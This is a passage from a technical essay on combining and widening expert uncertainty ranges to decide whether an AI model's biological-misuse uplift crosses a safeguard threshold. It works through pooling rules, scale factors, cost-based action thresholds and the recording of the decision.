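Suppose one evaluator gives a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.0 for a model's average uplift and another gives 2.0 to 6.0. The developer's threshold is still 5. The calculations below assume that each evaluator's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

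### What each rule does to the width

The simplest rule is to average the low ends and the high ends separately. On the logarithmic scale, this gives a low end of √(1.2 × 2.0), or about 1.5, and a high end of √(3.0 × 6.0), or about 4.2. The width of the combined range on that scale is exactly the average of the two evaluators' widths, however much they disagree.

The analyst can instead average the evaluators' probabilities, which produces a mixture. The first evaluator sees a 9.8% chance that the true uplift is below 1.32, and the second sees a 0.2% chance. These average to 5%, so 1.32 is the mixture's 5th percentile. The 95th percentile, found the same way, is 5.3. On the logarithmic scale, this range is 1.4 times as wide as the one from averaging the ends of their ranges.

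The outer envelope runs from the lowest low end to the highest high end, here 1.2 to 6.0.

| Rule | Combined range | Width relative to the evaluators' average | Chance that uplift exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the ends | 1.5 to 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| Mixture | 1.3 to 5.3 | 1.4 | 6.8% |
| Envelope | 1.2 to 6.0 | 1.6 | not defined |

The evaluators can also discuss the question until they agree on a range, which could have any width.

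*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) gives the formula behind the difference between the first two rows. The variance of a mixture is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their central estimates. In the example, about half the total variance comes from disagreement between the evaluators, and averaging the ends of their ranges leaves that half out.

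If the evaluators disagree strongly, averaging the ends of their ranges can give an absurd result. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. The average is 5 to 6, which overlaps neither. For uplift, ranges of 1.0 to 1.5 and 6 to 9 average to about 2.4 to 3.7, which is below the threshold of 5 even though one evaluator is almost certain that the model is above it. Under the mixture, the chance that the model is above the threshold is 50%.

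### The dispute over averaging percentiles

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, 2013) defend averaging percentiles, which for 90% ranges means averaging the lower ends and averaging the upper ends. They show that this gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always a narrower distribution. They argue that the narrower distribution can still be a better forecast, even when the one from averaging probabilities is already overconfident, because the two have different shapes. Their evidence comes from professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation.

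Cooke tested both methods on 49 professional panels and found that averaging percentiles was much less reliable than the equally weighted mixture. The statistical accuracy of averaged percentiles was below 0.05 in 28 panels and below 0.001 in 15, while the mixture fell below 0.05 in only two. In a panel of six experts on oil emissions and prices, the mixture scored 0.88 and averaged percentiles about two in ten billion. Averaging percentiles did better in some panels, such as one on food prices after Brexit, where it scored 0.71 and the mixture 0.11. Cooke could not predict where averaging percentiles would do badly from the size of a panel or the number of test questions, because that depends on where the true values fall.

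Averaging the experts' medians also gave worse middle estimates. Cooke found that the typical error (a geometric mean) was 63% of the true value with this method, compared with 43% for the median of the mixture. For ratios, averaging on a logarithmic scale should remove some of this disadvantage. If two experts have medians of 1 and 9 and equally wide ranges on that scale, the ordinary average is 5, but both the logarithmic average and the mixture's median are 3. But the logarithmic scale does not restore the missing width.

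Cooke recommends averaging percentiles for interpolation. If an evaluator has given ranges for people with one year of laboratory training and people with three, averaging the two low ends and the two high ends is a reasonable way to estimate a range for people with two years. A mixture would treat the difference between the two groups as uncertainty about the group in between.

### How much of the stretching pooling has already done

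A mixture of well-calibrated ranges is too wide. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proves that mixing well-calibrated experts can only make the result less well calibrated. For example, suppose two experts are well calibrated and their errors are independent. The probability each expert gave to values below the truth is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the mixture averages the two probabilities. The truth falls below the mixture's 5th percentile only if this average is less than 5%, which happens 0.5% of the time. The same is true at the top end, so the mixture's "90%" range contains the truth 99% of the time.

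Hora also shows that mixing can improve calibration when the experts are overconfident, because the extra width partly makes up for their own ranges being too narrow. The next table gives the hit rates of combined ranges when every evaluator's 90% range is half as wide as it should be. It assumes equally wide ranges and errors that follow a bell curve.

| Evaluators | Averaging the ends | Mixture | Envelope |
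|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Two with independent errors | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Three with independent errors | 85% | 96% | 98% |
| Any number with identical errors | 59% | 59% | 59% |

Mixing the ranges of two independent evaluators widens them almost as much as they need. If the analyst had first widened each range by the correct factor of 2, the mixture would have contained the true value 99% of the time. If the evaluators all make the same error, mixing their ranges does not correct it, and the combined range still needs widening by the full factor.

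Real groups seem closer to the table's last row than to its other rows. In *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, Park and Budescu (2015) put people from earlier experiments into random groups of different sizes and combined their ranges. In Soll and Klayman's data, where people had given 80% ranges, neither averaging the ends nor the mixture gave a hit rate above 65%, even with 16 people. If those people's errors had been independent, the mixture would have contained the truth almost every time, so most of their errors must have been in the same direction.

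In an experiment with German traders and students, individuals' 90% ranges contained the truth only 22% to 33% of the time. The envelope, which runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound, overcorrected in large groups, where it contained the truth almost 100% of the time. Adding an evaluator can widen the envelope but never narrow it, so a developer could move the upper end past a threshold just by inviting more evaluators.

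As a compromise, Park and Budescu propose using the lower quartile of the low ends and the upper quartile of the high ends. If five evaluators give low ends of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 and high ends of 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.5 and 6.0, the combined range is 1.2 to 4.5. The envelope would be 1.0 to 6.0, and taking the median of each end would give 1.3 to 3.5. With eight people, the quartile rule reached 81.5% on Soll and Klayman's questions, close to the 80% target.

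It did less well with people who were only slightly overconfident. In a third experiment, students' 90% ranges for share prices already contained the actual price 82% of the time. When four or more students' ranges were combined, the quartile rule and the mixture both produced ranges that contained it more than 90% of the time, and taking medians worked best. Hora and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, likewise find that medians are better calibrated than mixtures when experts are independent and well calibrated. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017), in *Combining Interval Forecasts*, conclude that the best rule depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how much their errors are related. An analyst therefore needs some evidence about both before choosing a rule.

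### Panels of three to ten people

In Hora's data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts in the mixture rose from one to five or six, and only modestly after that. A developer with three chemists would gain from finding two or three more, particularly if they have worked with different evidence. Going from six experts to ten is probably worth less than spending the same money on test questions. The quartile rule needs at least four people, and Park and Budescu suggest the envelope for smaller groups.

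The size of a panel also affects how much a dissenting opinion counts. Suppose one evaluator sees a 30% chance that uplift exceeds 5 and the others see almost none. In a mixture of three evaluators, the chance is about 10%, so the upper end of the 90% range is above 5. In a mixture of ten, the chance is about 3% and the upper end is below 5, even though the dissenter has the same evidence. The analyst should therefore show the individual ranges next to the combined one and ask any dissenter whose range crosses the threshold for their reasons.

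### Widening when results disagree

Physicists have a formula for widening a combined result when the measurements disagree. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration, publishes reference values for the properties of particles. According to the Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024), it first calculates an average in which each measurement x has a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its stated standard deviation. It then measures the disagreement:

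χ² = sum of (x − average)² / σ²

If the stated uncertainties of N independent measurements are right, χ² should be about N − 1. The group multiplies the uncertainty of the average by a scale factor, which Mishima and Oda (2025), in *Implementing Errors on Errors*, write as

S = the larger of 1 and √(χ² / (N − 1))

The group reasons that a large χ² probably means at least one experiment has underestimated its errors. Since nobody knows which, the group treats all the errors as too small by the same factor, S. It leaves the average unchanged and publishes S so that readers can undo the correction. If χ² is very large, the group may give no average at all.

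For the two evaluators, the analyst works with logarithms and divides half the width of each 90% range by 1.645 to get σ. The weighted average is 2.4, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 3.5. This range is narrower than either evaluator's own because the formula treats the evaluators as independent sources of evidence. χ² is 1.9, so S is about 1.4. The corrected range is 1.5 to 4.0, which is still slightly narrower than the range from averaging the ends.

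With very few evaluators, the scale factor S depends heavily on luck. If three evaluators with independent errors all give ranges half as wide as they should be, there is a 22% chance that they agree closely enough for S to be 1. With ten evaluators the chance is about 1%. S also exceeds 1 for three well-calibrated evaluators 37% of the time.

Mishima and Oda call the rule practical but say it lacks a clear theoretical foundation. They compare two alternatives that treat each stated uncertainty as itself uncertain, which gives the errors heavier tails than a bell curve. Heavier tails fit the evidence on large errors better, but the analyst has to decide beforehand how unreliable the stated uncertainties are, and a panel of three provides little evidence about that.

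### When evaluators agree because they share sources

The scale factor can't detect an error that all the evaluators share. If four evaluators have read the same uplift trial and all answer 1.2 to 3.0, χ² is zero and S is 1. The weighted average then has a range of 1.5 to 2.4, half as wide as each evaluator's range, even though the four together know no more about the model than one of them does.

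Partly shared errors can hide overconfidence too. If every range is too narrow by a factor k and the evaluators' errors are equally correlated, χ²/(N − 1) will on average be

k² × (1 − correlation)

With k = 2 and a correlation of 0.75, this is exactly 1. The evaluators disagree just as much as their stated ranges imply, so the formula typically makes little or no correction. For a panel of four, the range around the weighted average would need to be 3.6 times as wide.

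The Particle Data Group has less trouble combining measurements than an AI developer would have combining evaluators' ranges. Chance errors, which are easier to estimate, are often at least as large as the other errors in its data, and it tries to select measurements that are not closely related. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities mostly read the same few trials and system cards, and they must all make an assumption about how harmless laboratory work compares with the real task.

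When the group knows that several results contain the same error, it averages the independent parts first and adds the shared part afterwards. An analyst can do the same by asking evaluators to separate doubts about their own judgement from doubts they all share. Suppose four evaluators each think their own judgement could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way, and all accept that the proxy task could be misleading by a factor of 1.4. Averaging halves the independent part on the logarithmic scale, from ln 1.5 = 0.41 to 0.20, while the shared part stays at ln 1.4 = 0.34. Combining them as √(0.20² + 0.34²) gives 0.39, a factor of about 1.5. Treating all the doubts as independent would have given 1.3, but the factor can't fall below 1.4 however many evaluators join the panel.

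A mixture of evaluators' ranges doesn't narrow when the evaluators agree, which makes it safer than a weighted average, but it can give too much weight to one source. Hartley and French note that methods that average experts' probabilities ignore correlation between experts. They also note that early Bayesian methods, which treated experts as interchangeable, often produced very narrow and overconfident results. Their method groups experts with similar opinions before combining their judgments.

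A small panel can do this by hand, grouping people by the evidence they rely on. For example, three evaluators who rely on the same trial might give a range of 1.2 to 3.0, while a fourth with different evidence gives 2.0 to 6.0. A mixture of the four individual ranges gives a 3.4% chance of uplift above 5, and a mixture of the two groups gives 6.8%. The second figure is more reasonable if the three have no evidence besides the trial.

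### Agreement produced by discussion

Discussion often makes ranges more alike, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Suppose the two evaluators talk and then give new ranges of 1.4 to 3.8 and 1.6 to 4.4. Each range is about as wide as before, but the mixture narrows from 1.3–5.3 to 1.5–4.1, the chance of uplift above 5 drops from about 7% to 1%, and the scale factor falls from 1.4 to 1.

This agreement may be an improvement. The second evaluator might have expected a high uplift because they misread the baseline, and the first might have pointed that out. But the second may also have moved out of politeness or deference to a more senior colleague, in which case the original disagreement was better evidence of the two evaluators' uncertainty than their agreement is. The simulated expert who abandoned a correct answer after learning it was an outlier shows that people can move in the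 wrong direction.

The analyst should therefore collect private ranges before any discussion and ask everyone who changes an answer to name the fact or argument that persuaded them. If they can, the second answers should replace the first. Otherwise, using the mixture of the first answers is safer. Hartley and French describe a stricter approach, in which experts share and agree on the evidence, and the analyst then uses Bayes' theorem to calculate what it implies. That would immediately reveal that three people were relying on one trial, but somebody would still have to judge how strong each piece of evidence is.

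If a panel must agree on a single range, the analyst can't measure how much its members disagree. The analyst can still test the panel like an individual, by asking it to agree on ranges for the test questions too.

### Whether to stretch or pool first

The order of operations matters most with mixtures. The table shows what happens to the two evaluators' original ranges when the analyst uses a stretch factor of 2, which is the right factor for each evaluator alone.

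| Procedure | Combined range | Width relative to the evaluators' original average |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch each range, then average the ends | 0.9 to 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Average the ends, then stretch | 0.9 to 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Stretch each range, then mix | 0.9 to 8.3 | 2.2 |
| Mix, then stretch | 0.7 to 11.3 | 2.8 |

The last procedure, which stretches the mixture by a factor derived from individual ranges, is the clearest case of double correction. Overconfident evaluators disagree by more than their ranges imply, and mixing their ranges already widens the result to cover that disagreement. Stretching the mixture then corrects for much of the same error again. Stretching the individual ranges before mixing them also corrects twice, but to a lesser degree.

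The best solution is to measure the widening factor, k, on the combined ranges. The analyst asks every evaluator the same test questions, combines their ranges for each question using the rule chosen for the real question, and calculates k from the errors of the combined ranges. This k accounts for any widening the rule has already done and any errors the evaluators share. If the combined 90% ranges already contain about 90% of the correct answers, no further widening is necessary. The result applies only to that panel and rule, so the analyst has to recalculate k after adding an evaluator or switching from a mixture to medians.

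When the analyst has factors only for individuals, perhaps because the evaluators answered different test questions, it is better to stretch each person's range by their own factor before pooling, as Hartley and French do. Averaging the ends afterwards adds no further width. The combined range will be about right if the evaluators' errors are mostly shared, as Park and Budescu's results suggest, but too wide if the errors are independent.

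When evaluators are far apart, averaging their stretched ranges can still give a range that overlaps none of their original ones. If the original ranges are 1.0 to 1.5 and 6 to 9, stretching each by 2 and averaging the ends gives 2.0 to 4.5, while the mixture of the original ranges gives about 1.0 to 8.6. The analyst should calculate both and use the wider one, which applies the larger of the two corrections instead of multiplying them. Cooke's panels would be a good test of this rule because their data are public.

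The Particle Data Group's formula automatically leads to the same choice if the analyst stretches the ranges first. Doubling every evaluator's σ divides χ² by four, so S halves, but never drops below 1. The final range is therefore wider than the uncorrected one by a factor of k or the original S, whichever is larger. For the two evaluators, that gives 1.2 to 4.9. Calculating S first and then stretching by 2 would multiply the two corrections and give 0.9 to 6.4, which puts the upper end above the threshold.

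## Deciding with a stretched range

To decide whether to adopt stronger safeguards, a developer needs to estimate the probability that a model's uplift is above the dangerous level, and to judge how high that probability must be to justify the safeguards. The stretch factor has a large effect on the estimated probability.

### The chance that uplift exceeds the threshold

In the running example, the panel's 90% range is 1.2 to 3.0 and the threshold is 5. If the panel's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, half the width of the range is 1.645 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is

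σ = ln(3.0/1.2) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.279

On a log scale, the threshold of 5 is ln(5/1.9) = 0.97 above the panel's central estimate of 1.9. That is 3.5 standard deviations, so under a bell curve the chance of a dangerous model is 0.025%. Stretching the range by k = 2 doubles σ, which puts the threshold 1.74 standard deviations away and raises the chance to 4%, about 160 times as high, with the central estimate unchanged. At k = 3 the chance is 12%.

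The threshold may be uncertain too. Suppose the developer chose 5 after experts put the dangerous level between 3 and 8, with 90% confidence. The centre of that range is 4.9 and its σ is 0.298. The analyst now asks whether uplift exceeds the dangerous level, wherever that is, and divides the distance between the centres by the combined uncertainty:

ln(4.9/1.9) / √(0.279² + 0.298²) = 2.3 standard deviations

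The chance is about 1% with both ranges as given and 12% with both stretched by 2. This calculation only makes sense if the range from 3 to 8 reflects uncertainty about where the danger begins, not indecision about how much risk to tolerate.

The formula assumes that errors about uplift are unrelated to errors about the dangerous level, which is doubtful when the same people estimate both. Evaluators who underestimate attackers' skill may put uplift too low and the dangerous level too high. A correlation of −0.5 between the two errors raises the 12% to 17%, while a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 5%.

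Heavier tails change these results less than one might expect. The table compares a bell curve to a distribution with exponential tails and the same 90% range.

| Stretch factor | Threshold of 5, bell curve | Threshold of 5, exponential tails | Threshold of 3 to 8, bell curve | Threshold of 3 to 8, exponential tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as given) | 0.025% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 4.4% | 12% | 11% |
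| 3 | 12% | 10% | 22% | 19% |

With the original range, exponential tails make exceeding a fixed threshold fifteen times as likely as a bell curve does. Once the range is stretched by a given factor k, the choice of curve hardly matters, because the threshold is then close to the upper end of the 90% range, and both curves put 5% above that end by definition. But the choice of curve also affects k. For a hit rate of 50%, the bell curve gives a factor of 2.44 and a 7.7% chance of exceeding 5, while exponential tails give a factor of 3.32 and an 11.5% chance.

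An analyst who is unsure of k should calculate the chance of exceeding the threshold at each plausible value of k, then average those chances. If k values of 1, 2 and 3 are equally plausible, the average chance of exceeding a threshold of 5 is 5.5%, compared with 4.1% at the average k of 2.

### The probability at which to act

Acting needlessly wastes the cost of the safeguards, A. Failing to act on a dangerous model costs B, which is the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, acting is better on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, or

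p > A / (A + B)

Developers often compare the upper end of a 90% range with the threshold, which means they act when there is at least a 5% chance that the model exceeds it. In doing so they assume, usually without having discussed it, that missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

A worked example that includes costs can take its harm figure from Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considers a future AI system that enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers with planning. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual probability of an individual or very small group causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. His scenario is more severe than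 a fivefold uplift at one step, so the figure serves here only as an order of magnitude.

The other numbers are invented. Suppose stronger safeguards would prevent only a tenth of this harm, because attackers could switch to other models or get around the filters, and would cost the developer and its legitimate users $500 million a year. Then A is $0.5 billion, B is $9.5 billion ($10 billion of prevented harm minus the $0.5 billion cost), and the developer should act if the chance is at least 5%. With a threshold of exactly 5 and k = 2, the chance is 4.1%, slightly too low to justify the safeguards. With the uncertain threshold, the chance rises to 12%, which is clearly enough to justify them.

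The answer also depends on whose estimate of harm the developer uses. Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters review his model. The whole group's median estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, which would raise the probability threshold for acting to about 10%. The subject-matter experts' medians imply only 2,000, which would raise the threshold to 29%, so even a 12% chance would not justify the safeguards.

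The decision also depends on whose costs are counted. The developer pays for much of the safeguards, while the public suffers nearly all of the harm. A company that expected to bear 1% of the $10 billion in harm would never find a $500 million safeguard worthwhile, even if the danger were certain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly notes that, when deciding which companies need audits, some stakeholders will tolerate needless audits more readily than missed dangers, while others will do the opposite. For this reason, the developer's commercial staff should not be the only people who set A and B.

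A regulator could avoid weighing costs case by case by setting a limit on expected harm. Other safety-critical industries judge risks by severity and likelihood together, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Murray and colleagues note that US aviation rules require any failure that would prevent a safe landing to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. Anterola and colleagues compare the expected annual harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks with limits of $500 million and $1 billion. They took the larger figure from California's SB 53, which they acknowledge applies it to a single incident. If a dangerous model would add $100 billion in harm a year, a regulator would have to act once the probability that a model is dangerous reached 1% to keep expected harm below $1 billion.

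Safeguards also vary in strength. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises thresholds that treat a model as safe just below a line and risky just above it, and recommends intermediate limits. Suppose the developer could also choose lighter safeguards that cost $50 million a year and would prevent $5 billion of the harm. These are worth the cost if the probability is at least 1%. The stronger set costs $450 million more and prevents another $5 billion, so it becomes the better choice at 9%. At 4%, the developer would therefore use the lighter safeguards instead of none.

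### From a probability to a safety margin

Calculating a probability for every model is laborious, so a developer may prefer to work out in advance which best guess should trigger action. On the logarithmic scale, this is the threshold minus the stretched uncertainty:

level at which to act = threshold / e^(z × k × σ)

Here z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the chosen probability in the upper tail, which is 1.645 for 5%. In the running example, with k = 2, the divisor, or safety margin, is 2.5, so the developer should act when a panel's best guess reaches 2.0. Acting at 1% would require a margin of 3.7, and acting at 10% would require a margin of 2.0.

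An early-warning level must also allow for progress between assessments. With the factor of 1.5 assumed earlier, the developer should set the warning at 2.0/1.5, or about 1.3. Keeping the two factors separate lets outsiders see how much of the buffer accounts for expert error.

With the uncertain threshold, the margin at 5% grows to 3.8 and the level at which to act falls to 1.3. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a warning level of 0.9, which even a useless model would exceed. The developer would then need either better evidence or safeguards on every model.

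A rule can also use the low end of a range, and then widening has the opposite effect. Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for stronger safeguards against cyberattacks, based on a simulated 32-step intrusion into a company's network. The safeguards would apply once the lower confidence limit on a model's completion rate is above zero. Two completions in ten attempts, for example, give an interval of about 3% to 56%. They argue, correctly, that a line between "never" and "sometimes" is harder to dispute than any particular rate. But the lower limit is above zero after a single success, so the interval adds nothing to the rule. A model that fails all ten attempts doesn't trigger it, though its true completion rate could be as high as 31%.

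For the panel's uplift estimates, if a developer acts only when the low end of the stretched range passes 5, the best guess must pass 12.5. If the developer acts when the high end passes 5, the best guess only has to pass 2.0. Widening the range therefore delays action under the first rule and hastens it under the second, so a developer should decide which end triggers action before discussing how far to stretch the range.

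### Ranges in a model of many steps

Estimates of harm usually come from multiplying several uncertain quantities. Righetti's model has six: how many people have a given level of training, what share could make a virus, what share would avoid being stopped, what share would try, how likely an attack is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

Suppose experts know each of six quantities to within a factor of just under 2 either way, at 90% confidence, and their errors are independent. The variances of the logarithms add up, and the log of the total has a standard deviation of 1. With a bell curve, the mean is then

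mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

or 1.6 times the median. If the analyst stretches every step by 2, the standard deviation of the total doubles to 2 and the mean becomes 7.4 times the median, though no best guess has changed. High and low errors don't cancel, because an outcome ten times the median adds nine medians to the sum, while one at a tenth of the median takes away only 0.9.

Stretching each step by 2 stretches the total by exactly 2, so the total shouldn't be stretched again. Multiplying the upper ends of the six ranges is also a mistake. Before stretching, that would give 56 times the median, while the 95th percentile of the total is 5.2 times the median.

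Assuming that the errors are independent is itself generous. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that most current models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. A correlation of 0.3 between every pair of the six errors would raise the mean from 1.6 to 3.5 times the median, even without stretching the ranges. Righetti's results show how strongly two quantities can interact. When he raised only graduates' success rate to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year, and when he raised only their willingness to attack to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. Raising both gave more than 100,000.

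Murray and colleagues partly allow for such links by drawing all the values in each simulation from the same expert, so a generally pessimistic expert stays pessimistic at every step. They otherwise treat the quantities as independent. Modelling every link would take many more judgements, since ten quantities form 45 pairs.

### Prudence or an artefact

Using the higher mean is prudent to the extent that the experts' ranges are too narrow, and there is good evidence that they are. The exact multiple is much less reliable. At a standard deviation of 2, half of the mean comes from the 2.3% of outcomes that are more than 55 times the median, and test questions provide almost no evidence about outcomes that extreme. If harm can't exceed the distribution's 95th percentile, the mean falls from 7.4 to 4.0 times the median.

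Exponential tails at each step move the mean the other way, to 12 times the median at k = 2. At k = 3.32, the factor needed for a 50% hit rate with these tails, the mean is more than ten million times the median. That number is not a sound basis for decisions, because the formula behind it allows more victims than there are people.

Murray and colleagues avoid impossible values by using distributions with fixed limits, but an upper limit fitted to an expert's own range can rule out outcomes the expert overlooked. They recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. It seems best to give each quantity a limit that someone has argued for, and to report how much of the mean comes from the most extreme few percent. For deaths in an epidemic, Righetti did have several sources to compare. Most implied an average of 1 to 4.5 million, which fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 million when he left out epidemics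 that kill more than 100 million people. The historical record justifies giving such epidemics some weight, but forecasters thought deliberate epidemics of that size were much less likely than the record would suggest.

When acting has a cost, the decision can depend on whether the developer uses the mean or the median harm. Righetti's headline death tolls are medians of his simulations, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year for the more capable AI system. If the distribution is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median. For a developer that weighs average harm against average cost, using the mean would lower the threshold for acting from 5% to about 1%, even before widening the range.

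### Step-by-step models or direct estimates

Some people doubt that risk models should multiply steps at all. After SaferAI published its models of cyberattacks, a critic argued publicly that describing the AI model to experts and asking them directly for the annual damage would be more accurate. The critic said that multiplication misses how attacks become more common when they are profitable, and how defenders spend more as losses mount. The critic also thought that experts who agree on the narrow questions but not on the total must disagree with the risk model's structure, so the model hides their disagreement.

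SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. They cited older research in which breaking a question down improved the answers. A model also shows where the risk comes from, which a single total can't. But they conceded that they don't know whether the gain at each step remains after the estimates are multiplied together.

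Righetti's review offers a little evidence. His 11 reviewers estimated each quantity, saw what the model implied, and then gave an "all things considered" estimate that could differ from it. Overall, the model was a good approximation to their final views, though several departed from it. But the reviewers had already read his reasoning and seen the model's output, which weakens this evidence. A fairer test would ask half the experts for the total first.

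The critic seems right that leaving out how attackers and defenders respond could matter more than any error in the steps, and widening the ranges for the steps is a poor substitute for including those responses. A developer can ask for both a direct estimate and one from the model. If the two are far apart, the analyst should find out what is missing from one of them before widening either.

### Stretching too far

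A large enough factor makes every model look dangerous. The table shows the chance that uplift exceeds 5 for three models whose original ranges are equally wide on the logarithmic scale.

| Best guess for uplift | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | under 0.001% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1.9 | 0.025% | 4.1% | 19% |
| 3.5 | 10% | 26% | 37% |

A developer that adds safeguards when the chance reaches 5% would add them only to the third model at k = 2, but to all three at k = 4. Above k = 3.5, even a model the panel considers useless, with a best guess of 1, would get safeguards. As k grows, every model's chance approaches 50%, and the evaluators' knowledge of how the models differ stops affecting the decision. Legitimate biologists also lose access to models that could have helped them, and the developer has less reason to listen when a panel is truly worried.

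Protecting every model may still be the right policy where safeguards are cheap. The developer should then adopt that policy openly and have the evaluators work on the next threshold.

A factor measured on narrow ranges for single quantities is no guide to how far to stretch a range that is already wide. Righetti's reviewers put expected deaths with the more capable AI system at 8,000 a year, with a 90% range of 550 to 250,000. Stretching that range by 2 gives about 40 to 7.8 million. At his central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the upper end would mean about three successful attacks every year.

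The right amount of caution also depends on how the estimate will be used. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting thresholds may require conservative, upper-bound estimates, while rougher or lower estimates may be enough for choosing between safeguards. If an analyst stretches the range for one attack route more than for another, that route may look like the priority only because less is known about it. Analysts should therefore give the stretched ranges to whoever decides on the threshold and the original best guesses to whoever ranks the safeguards.

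### Widening or finding out more

Widening a range takes no extra resources, but it can only make the developer more cautious. Another trial can show that the added caution is unnecessary or that the developer should have been cautious sooner.

In the case with costs, if the threshold is exactly 5 and k is 2, leaving the safeguards off costs $410 million a year on average, slightly less than the $500 million the safeguards cost. A new trial might measure uplift to within a factor of 1.6 either way, counting both sampling error and doubts about the proxy task. If the measured uplift were 2, the chance that the true uplift exceeds 5 would fall from 4% to about 0.01%. If it were more than 3.8, that chance would be above 5% and the developer should use the safeguards. Averaged over the results that are plausible under the panel's stretched range, the trial would save about $300 million a year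 before its own cost.

The same trial is worth much less if the dangerous level is the main unknown. If that level is somewhere between 3 and 8 and both ranges are stretched by 2, a trial result of 2 lowers the chance only from 12% to 8%. That is still above the 5% at which the developer would act, so the result would not change its decision. The developer would do better to pay for research on how many people attempt attacks and where they fail.

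Asking the panel more test questions costs less than a trial and can reduce k. Righetti spent $8,000 in total, paying each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400 for about five hours' work. A similar session might show that the panel needs a factor of only 1.3, which would lower the 12% chance to about 4%, or a factor of 3, which would raise it to 22%. Either result is worth far more than $8,000 when a $500 million decision depends on it, though a single session can't determine k precisely.

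Trials take months, and the developer has to decide whether to keep safeguards on in the meantime. In this example, eight weeks of safeguards would cost about $77 million, while eight weeks without them would carry about $63 million in expected harm at a 4% chance. With figures this close, the safeguards should probably stay on, because removing them later is easier than undoing an attack.

### Recording the decision

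Anyone who can choose the stretch factor after seeing the result can pick one that gives the answer they want. Anterola and colleagues guard against a similar problem in cyber tests by fixing the number of attempts, the computing budget and the test software in advance. A developer can do the same for expert ranges with a one-page record. The entries below continue the running example, using an invented test of the panel.

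| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Average uplift for people with an undergraduate science education at the defined step, compared with the same people without the model |
| Raw ranges | Uplift 1.2 to 3.0, dangerous level 3 to 8, both at 90% (each evaluator's own range attached) |
| Stretch factor | 2 for both ranges, bell curve on a logarithmic scale |
| Source of the factor | The panel's combined ranges contained 12 of 20 test answers about uplift. No test exists for the dangerous level, so its factor is borrowed |
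| Chance that uplift exceeds the dangerous level | 12% |
| Result at two other factors | 6% at k = 1.5, 22% at k = 3 |
| Probability at which to act | 5%, from $500 million in costs and $10 billion in harm prevented |
| Decision | Apply the stronger safeguards |
| Who may change the factor | A named person outside the team that releases the model, in writing, with the old factor and result kept on record |
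| What reopens the decision | A more capable model, a new trial, new test answers, or evidence against an assumption above |

The results at the other two factors show whether the choice of k affects the decision. Here the developer would act at all three factors, so someone who prefers 1.5 has no reason to hold up the decision. If some results were above 5% and others below, the choice of k would determine whether the developer acts, and the person approving the release should know that.

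The last row follows Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop participants generally preferred updating a risk model whenever the evidence changes over updating it only on fixed dates. Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the evidence and confidence behind each assumption, so that whoever maintains the model can tell which assumptions a new finding undermines. The borrowed factor for the dangerous level is the weakest entry in this record, so it is the first to revisit.
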